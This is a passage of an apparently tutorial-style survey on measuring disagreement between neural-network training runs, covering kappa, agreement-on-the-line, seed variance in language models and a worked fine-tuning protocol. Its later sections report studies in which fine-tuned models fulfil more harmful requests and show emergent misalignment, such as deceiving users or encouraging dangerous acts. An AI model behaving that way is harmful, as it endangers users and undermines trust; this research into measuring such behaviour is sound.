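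| ImageNet-V2, a new set of similar photographs | 2.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Satellite images from later years and other regions | 1.3 points | 9.0 points |
| Tissue samples from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 5.5 points | 6.8 points |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras (iWildCam) | 5.0 points | 7.4 points |

The method fails on the last two datasets, where neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line closely. For agreement, a straight line explained only 23% of the variation on Camelyon17 and 42% on iWildCam, compared with over 97% on the others in the table. A user following the third step would therefore have seen the problem in both cases. But that step checks only whether the agreement points form a line. If every model relies on the same shortcut, agreement can stay high and still follow a line while accuracy falls sharply.

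The method also needs labelled familiar data and a varied set of models. Baek and colleagues used at least 150 models for most datasets and 50 for ImageNet-V2. Ten runs of one network with matched in-distribution scores work well for a kappa test but poorly for this method, because their points are too close together to determine a line reliably. One solution that takes little compute is to save copies of a network at different stages of training. With copies from a single run, ALine-D's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. The agreement and accuracy lines also seem to match only for neural networks. For older methods such as random forests, agreement on the foggy images followed a different line from accuracy.

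### Fine-tuned models and the choice of randomness

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights may agree too much for this method. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) varied one thing at a time between such runs: the random initial weights of the output layer, the order of the training data, or the random 10% of the data used for training. Only varying the output layer's initial weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, runs agreed on unfamiliar inputs almost as much as on familiar ones, which makes a model look more robust than it is.

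The table gives the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score. The first column is for CLIP with only a new output layer trained, and the others are for fully fine-tuned language models.

| What differed between runs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer's initial weights | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
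| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Data subset | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Underspecification is a possible explanation, though the study does not offer one. Light fine-tuning leaves some combinations of the output layer's weights almost unchanged because the training data hardly constrain them. If those weights start at different random values in each run, the runs can behave differently on inputs where the weights matter. If every run starts with the same values, shuffling the data does little to make the runs differ. The choice of what to randomise had less effect in the fully fine-tuned models, and it has no effect in networks trained for a long time from scratch. A kappa test on lightly fine-tuned models should therefore randomise the output layer's starting weights too, or it may understate how much the answers depend on chance.

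Mixing models fine-tuned from different pretrained language models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, also produced matching lines. Raw agreement was again a poor estimate of accuracy. For CLIP on satellite images, it was off by an average of 141%, compared with 7% for ALine-S. These comparisons exclude datasets on which agreement didn't follow a line closely, and the method failed for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

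### Tests on more kinds of shift

The largest recent test, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), applied ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels to 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy, which is 1 if a method puts the models in exactly the right order. Agreement-on-the-line scored above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. It reached 0.97 on ObjectNet and above 0.99 on ImageNet-V2.

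The method did badly on datasets with a misleading cue. The correlation was 0.47 on Waterbirds, 0.16 on CelebA and −0.53 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. For these three, Yu and colleagues tested only a group on which models usually do worst, such as water birds on land. In CelebA, models learn to associate blond hair with women and then confidently label blond men as not blond. When they instead divided PACS by type of object, which creates groups without a strong misleading cue, correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.92.

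The method also failed on Camelyon17, where the correlation was −0.64, so choosing the model with the best predicted accuracy would have been worse than choosing at random. On ImageNet-A the correlation was only 0.20. That dataset consists of photographs that a strong classifier got wrong, and selecting inputs that a model misclassifies directly breaks the link between agreement and accuracy.

A high rank correlation means that the estimated accuracies are in the right order, but the estimates themselves can still be wrong. *ODP-Bench* compares models with different architectures on most datasets, so its results provide little evidence about choosing between seeds. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that methods of this kind become less reliable under shift because all their evidence comes from the models under test. It proposes adding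 a separate, more robust model as a reference.

Estimating an overall error rate is also different from finding the individual errors. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) simulated groups of 3 to 50 classifiers whose outputs a person could only partly review. When the person checked the 10% of cases with the highest Jensen-Shannon divergence, the share of errors found was 13 to 65 percentage points lower than when they checked the cases where the average prediction was least certain. Divergence doesn't measure doubt that all the classifiers share. If every classifier gives A a probability of 51%, divergence is zero, but the answer could easily be wrong. This problem doesn't arise with a table of votes, because each vote counts as certain and the two rankings are the same.

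### How much disagreement is normal

Even runs that are equally good disagree on some inputs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10. The best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. When Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the second half, so the apparent differences in quality were almost entirely luck.

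The runs' errors were close to independent across images. For example, 36.2% of runs were right about one image and 60.7% about another. Independence would predict that 21.97% of runs got both right, and 21.83% did. If errors were independent across all the images, the runs' accuracies would have a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the observed value was 0.149. Jordan estimated that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the standard deviation would be 0.033 percentage points.

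Calibration predicts how large this noise should be. With two possible answers, an input with vote share q contributes a variance of q(1 − q), which is half its disagreement. If disagreement equals error and a test has n inputs, the variance of a run's score is therefore about

error / (2n)

At 10% error on 10,000 inputs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. Jordan tested it on 511 two-way groupings of the CIFAR-10 classes, and it predicted the spread almost perfectly.

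Real differences in accuracy between runs appear on shifted data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the spread in accuracy after removing the noise from a limited test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2. On each of three more strongly shifted datasets, the variance was at least six times that on ImageNet-V2, and the standard deviation on sketches was 0.257 points. The cause is unknown. Large differences can also appear without shift. Fine-tuning the large version of BERT, which is prone to unstable training, produced a standard deviation of 2.08 points on familiar data, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version.

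Disagreement on a tenth of inputs is therefore normal for a network that gets a tenth of them wrong. As with borderline inputs, it doesn't have to mean that the runs learned different rules. Runs may also disagree more on unfamiliar inputs only because those inputs are harder, and the in-distribution control can't rule this out. A spread in scores between runs that independent errors can't explain is stronger evidence of different rules. The BERT runs showed such a spread on the swapped sentences in HANS.

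### Why kappa can't replace raw disagreement

These results all concern raw disagreement, not kappa. In the earlier example, where each run is independently right 90% of the time, the error is 0.10 and disagreement is 0.18 whatever the mix of answers. But kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.39 when one answer dominates, so 1 − κ rises from 0.36 to 0.61, and neither value is close to the error.

A reader who has only a published kappa and the answer proportions can recover the disagreement by multiplying 1 − κ by 1 − Pₑ.

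Agreement-on-the-line also requires raw agreement rather than kappa. The method plots agreement on familiar inputs against agreement on unfamiliar ones. If the mix of answers differs between the two sets, kappa's chance correction would shift the plotted agreement values without changing the accuracies they are used to estimate.

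## Running the test on large language models

The main obstacle to a kappa test on a large language model is cost. Ten training runs cost ten times as much as one, and few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model even once. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new pretraining runs for other researchers to study. Computing costs limited these to models with at most 410 million parameters (weights), whereas many models in everyday use have billions.

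Researchers can instead compare small models already pretrained from several seeds, fine-tune one pretrained model several times, or sample several answers from one finished model.

| Substitute | What varies | What agreement can show |
|---|---|---|
| Public suite of pretrained models | Initial weights and data order in pretraining | Whether pretraining determined the answer, for small models |
| Repeated fine-tuning | The fine-tuning seed | Whether fine-tuning determined the answer, given one base model |
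| Repeated sampling | The random choice of each word | How much one finished model's answers vary |

### Why sampling can't replace retraining

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token. Sampling repeatedly from one model measures the randomness of these draws, but it doesn't show whether a model trained with another seed would produce the same probabilities.

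Suppose a question has two possible answers, and let p be the probability that a particular run answers A. Two samples from that run match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Samples from different runs match less often on average, unless every run has the same p, and the difference is

same-run agreement − different-run agreement = 2 · Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p across runs. This difference is the part of the disagreement that comes from the training seed.

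| What the runs do | Two samples from one run match | Samples from two runs match |
|---|---|---|
| Every run always answers A | 100% | 100% |
| Half of all runs always answer A, half always answer B | 100% | 50% |
| Every run answers A half the time | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, a researcher could sample one model a thousand times and get the same answer every time, although that answer depends entirely on the training seed. In the third row, the samples look arbitrary, but every run has learned the same probabilities, which would be the right behaviour if the question asked for a coin flip.

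### Models pretrained from several seeds

The PolyPythias suite has 50 runs, including the five original models, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. The seed set the initial weights and how documents were shuffled and packed together. The few alternatives include MultiBERTs, which covers one size of an older type of model, and a set of GPT-2 runs, which covers two sizes. Another group trained ten copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but had not released them by 2025.

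Van der Wal and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions and computed Cohen's kappa between each run and the run with seed 0. On two sets of school science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If four answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

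Agreement between runs peaked early, when the models had barely begun to beat random guessing, so high agreement is not necessarily a sign of progress. The researchers suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong answer by default at that point. With more training, each run's answers grew steadily closer to its own final answers, but agreement between runs stayed flat.

Comparing every run with seed 0 uses only nine of the 45 possible pairs, and an unusual seed 0 run would affect all nine. Fleiss' kappa uses every pair. The questions were also ordinary benchmark questions, so the 0.5 is closer to a control than to a result for unfamiliar inputs.

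Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, were outliers. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and they were the only runs whose training loss spiked suddenly. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their scores dropped. Loss spikes are a useful criterion for excluding runs because they don't depend on the answers under test. Stopping a bad run early is harder, since the researchers needed weight statistics from at least 120,000 steps to predict final performance reliably.

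They describe the same pattern of kappa for all five sizes, but other measures change with size. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same 50 runs to compare attention, the weight a model gives to each token of a text. Agreement between a run and the average of the other nine of the same size rose from 0.78 at 14 million parameters to 0.95 at 160 million and 0.94 at 410 million. These figures describe the models' internal processing, and two runs with similar attention can still answer differently.

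### When runs converge and diverge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five seeds at each size gave to the next token. For distributions p and q, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

where the sum runs over every possible next token w. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Averaged over 4,662 tokens of held-out text, the divergence went through four phases:

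| Training steps | What happens between runs |
|---|---|
| 0–16 | Little change, since every run gives all tokens nearly equal probability |
| 16–256 | Rapid convergence, as the runs learn how common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | Rapid divergence, as they start to use the surrounding text |
| 2,000 onwards | Slow convergence, faster in larger models |

The models' predictions improved throughout, even in the third phase, so runs can all get better while growing less alike. The smallest models never came back together and ended about as far apart as they had started. (The five seeds included seed 3, one of the two outliers at the largest size.)

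The slow convergence seems to conflict with the flat kappa that van der Wal and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that probabilities can move closer together without changing which answer is most probable. The two studies also used different material. Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases when models chose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, but they again compared probabilities rather than answers.

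Training runs came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended further apart than they began. If the unfamiliar prompts call for rarer words than the control prompts, that difference alone may lower agreement.

### Three seeds in 96 artificial languages

Researchers can also train small models from scratch to study what models learn from a particular kind of data. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) studied action nominals, phrases such as "John's destruction of the city" that express an event as a noun. They built 96 artificial languages with different grammars and trained small GPT-2 models on each language from three seeds. They tested the models on 34 grammatical phenomena, with 100 pairs of sentences for each. A model passed a pair if it gave the correct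 sentence a higher length-adjusted probability than an altered version.

Their measure of seed disagreement was the highest of the three accuracies minus the lowest. The median was 0.020, or two percentage points, but the mean was 0.061 and the 90th percentile was 0.160. The seed therefore made little difference to most results but a large difference to a few. Phenomena with high disagreement tended to have low accuracy.

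Chance alone would produce part of that tendency. If three runs each had an independent 98% chance of passing each pair, their scores on 100 pairs would typically span about two points. At 70%, they would span about eight. But chance would rarely produce gaps of 16 points, so some of the largest gaps probably reflect real differences between runs.

Some low scores may also come from unclear questions. One test replaced a verb that takes an object with one that supposedly doesn't, as in "guest sighs host" for "guest insults host". Average accuracy was 76%, but 93% of the altered sentences were grammatical under the rules of the artificial language, mostly because the training text also used those verbs with an object.

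Similar scores can also hide disagreement on individual pairs, so it would be worth saving the answers and computing kappa as well.

### Repeated fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it with different seeds. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. They measured "consistency" as raw agreement averaged over the ten pairs of runs.

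Consistency ranged from 98.1% on SST2, which asks whether a film review is positive, to 67.6% on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. If both answers are equally common, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.96 and 0.35. Tasks with more training data tended to have higher consistency, but the correlation was only 0.41. All the inputs were familiar, so even a control set can have low agreement.

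Failed runs may explain some of the low figures. On one version of RTE, the average accuracy was 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points, and consistency was 71.8%. Two runs at about 47% and three at about 85% would give roughly that average and standard deviation. A run that gave every question the same answer could score about 47%, if that answer were correct for slightly less than half of the questions. Reporting each run's accuracy would show whether some runs failed in this way.

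Zhou and colleagues use MRPC, the paraphrase task, as their example of runs with similar accuracy but inconsistent answers. They report that average accuracy was 90.3% and that two runs were both right on only 52.3% of examples. These figures can't both be correct, because if each of two runs is wrong on 9.7% of examples, both must be right on at least 80.6%. Their figures for another task, CB, conflict in the same way. There is better evidence that runs with similar accuracy can give inconsistent answers, such as the ObjectNet results of D'Amour and colleagues.

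In safety tests, the answer compared between runs can be whether the model complies with a harmful request. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two general-purpose datasets, with five seeds each. They gave every model 440 requests that it should refuse and counted how many it fulfilled. In every case, the fine-tuned model fulfilled more than the original, so the direction of the effect didn't depend on the seed.

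The share of requests fulfilled varied between training seeds, from 73% to 82% in the most extreme group of five runs. If each of the five runs independently had a 78% chance of fulfilling any request, their scores would typically span about five percentage points. The observed nine-point spread is wider, but it was the largest among 40 such groups, so it overstates the usual effect of the seed.

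Fraser and colleagues also tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7. The score varied between tests, and the model refused one request for racist abuse on the first attempt but complied on another. A researcher who tests each model only once at 0.7 can't separate this randomness from the effect of the seed.

### Variation in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A seed test could show whether this out-of-distribution behaviour, which matters for safety, depends on the seed. Most of the 2026 evidence concerns other sources of variation, which a seed test has to keep fixed.

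In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice using different learning schedules, which control how large each training step is. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data better but behaved less harmfully. On a standard set of 24 questions, scored from 0 to 100, the largest gap between the scores of two such runs was 16 to 17 points. On sets of 200 and 320 questions, the largest gap was between 1.5 and 4.1 points.

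They attribute the large gaps to the small number of questions. The runs probably behaved differently on particular questions, and these differences cancelled out over a larger set. Random sampling should move a run's average by only about one point, because each of the 24 questions had 100 responses. The test therefore needed more questions, since more responses to the same 24 would not have helped.

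Runs with lower training loss tended to be more misaligned, with correlations of up to 0.84, so a seed test should compare runs with similar losses.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data inside the original model. Closer prompts produced more harmful responses after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which makes the correlation stronger than it would be for single prompts. Trivial additions that left a question's meaning unchanged could shift its average score by more than 50 points out of 100. They didn't report results from repeated seeds, so these results don't show whether retraining would change the answer to a given prompt.

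Every run in a seed test should use exactly the same training file, because small differences in the data can also affect behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that both misalignment and its removal by further training were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the examples.

Scoring also adds variation. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats each experiment with three seeds and averages the results. Moving the cutoff score for misalignment from 50 to 90 changed the misalignment rates, but the comparison before and after fine-tuning showed the same pattern.

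A single rate can also hide differences in what the models do. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and found that models with similar overall rates could show very different mixes of these behaviours. If one run deceives users and another encourages dangerous acts, putting both responses in a single "misaligned" category would count the runs as agreeing.

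### How far repeated samples can be trusted

Sampling is still useful for finding out how a finished model behaves. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues (2026) asked four language models factual questions, drew three answers to each, and studied the questions on which all three answers were wrong. They called the error a "Ghost" if at least two of the answers matched and "Flickering" if all three differed. For example, when asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, one model answered *Bleak House* three times and another gave three different wrong titles.

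To check whether three samples are enough, the researchers drew 18 answers from one model for each of 150 questions. The share of samples that gave the most common answer differed by about 0.14 on average between a single draw of three and the full 18. The Ghost or Flickering label stayed the same for about 79% of the wrongly answered questions. When they averaged over many draws of three, the error was about 0.009. Three samples per question can therefore be enough for an average over many questions, but not for deciding whether a particular answer is stable.

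If a model gives one wrong answer on 40% of attempts and a new wrong answer on each of the rest, no answer has a majority. But at least two of three samples will match 35% of the time, and when they do, the error will look stable.

Disagreement between samples is a common way to detect false answers, but it works poorly on those that stay the same across samples. Detectors are usually scored by AUC, the probability that they rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one, so 0.5 is chance. Disagreement scored 0.80 to 0.96 on Flickering errors but 0.34 to 0.55 on Ghosts. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because agreement between samples also separates the two groups. When Darshan and colleagues instead measured how much the full responses varied in wording or meaning, Flickering errors were still easier to detect, with AUCs 0.08 to 0.29 higher.

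The share of errors that were stable ranged from 16% to 77% across models and question sets. It also depended on the rule for matching answers. In one case, 65% of errors were stable when the rule compared words, but only 20% were when each answer had to imply the other. Anyone who sorts free text into categories for kappa must also choose a matching rule.

If a model consistently gives a false answer such as *Bleak House*, retraining it with different seeds might produce that title every time or a different one from each seed, so the mistake may not be shared across training runs.

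### A worked protocol for a fine-tuned model

Suppose a pharmacy fine-tunes an open model to answer customers' questions about medicines. In the training examples, the assistant either answers from the label or refers the customer to a pharmacist, and every question is about an adult. The pharmacy wants to know whether this training determined what the model does when the question is about a child. The numbers below are illustrative.

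1. **Runs.** Fine-tune the same base model ten times on the same file. Vary the data order, dropout and the starting values of any new weights. Before looking at the answers about children, exclude any run with a loss spike or a score on held-out adult questions more than two points below the median.
2. **Prompts.** Write 100 situations involving children and 100 involving adults, with three wordings of each. The adult questions are the control, so they should be new to the model, similar in length and vocabulary, and likely to draw a similar mix of answers.
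3. **Responses.** Draw five responses from every run to every prompt, at the temperature customers will get. That makes 30,000 responses.
4. **Coding.** Sort each response into "answers directly", "refers to a pharmacist" or "anything else". One judge model does all the sorting, without knowing which run wrote the response. Two people independently check 200 responses from each set. If the judge gives scores instead of categories, fix the cut-off beforehand and repeat the analysis with two others.
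5. **Analysis.** Compute agreement separately for pairs of responses from the same run and pairs from different runs. Use the different-run figure as raw agreement in the formula for Fleiss' kappa. To get confidence intervals, resample runs and situations, keeping the three wordings of each situation together.

The results might look like this:

| Illustrative figure | Adults (control) | Children (unfamiliar) |
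|---|---|---|
| Answers directly / refers / anything else | 50% / 46% / 4% | 44% / 50% / 6% |
| Agreement within a run | 94% | 88% |
| Agreement between runs | 92% | 66% |
| Chance agreement | 46% | 45% |
| Kappa between runs | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Judge matches the two people | 95% | 93% |

If the developer had sampled only one model, the 88% agreement between samples would have looked reassuring, but different runs disagree on 34% of comparisons about children. Sampling accounts for 12 percentage points of this disagreement and the seed for the other 22. On the adult questions, the seed accounts for only two points. If the interval for the difference in kappa were 0.30 to 0.60, the extra disagreement would be too large to explain by the choice of runs and situations.

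The report should give every row of the table, the number of runs excluded, and the interval. It should also state that all ten runs share one base model. The developer can then compare the runs' answers in each situation, decide which questions about children need a pharmacist, and add examples that make the rule clear.

If the budget covers only three runs, the same protocol can still reveal a problem, but finding none is much less reassuring. If a fifth of seeds led the model to answer questions about children directly when it should refer them, three runs would miss that behaviour about half the time.
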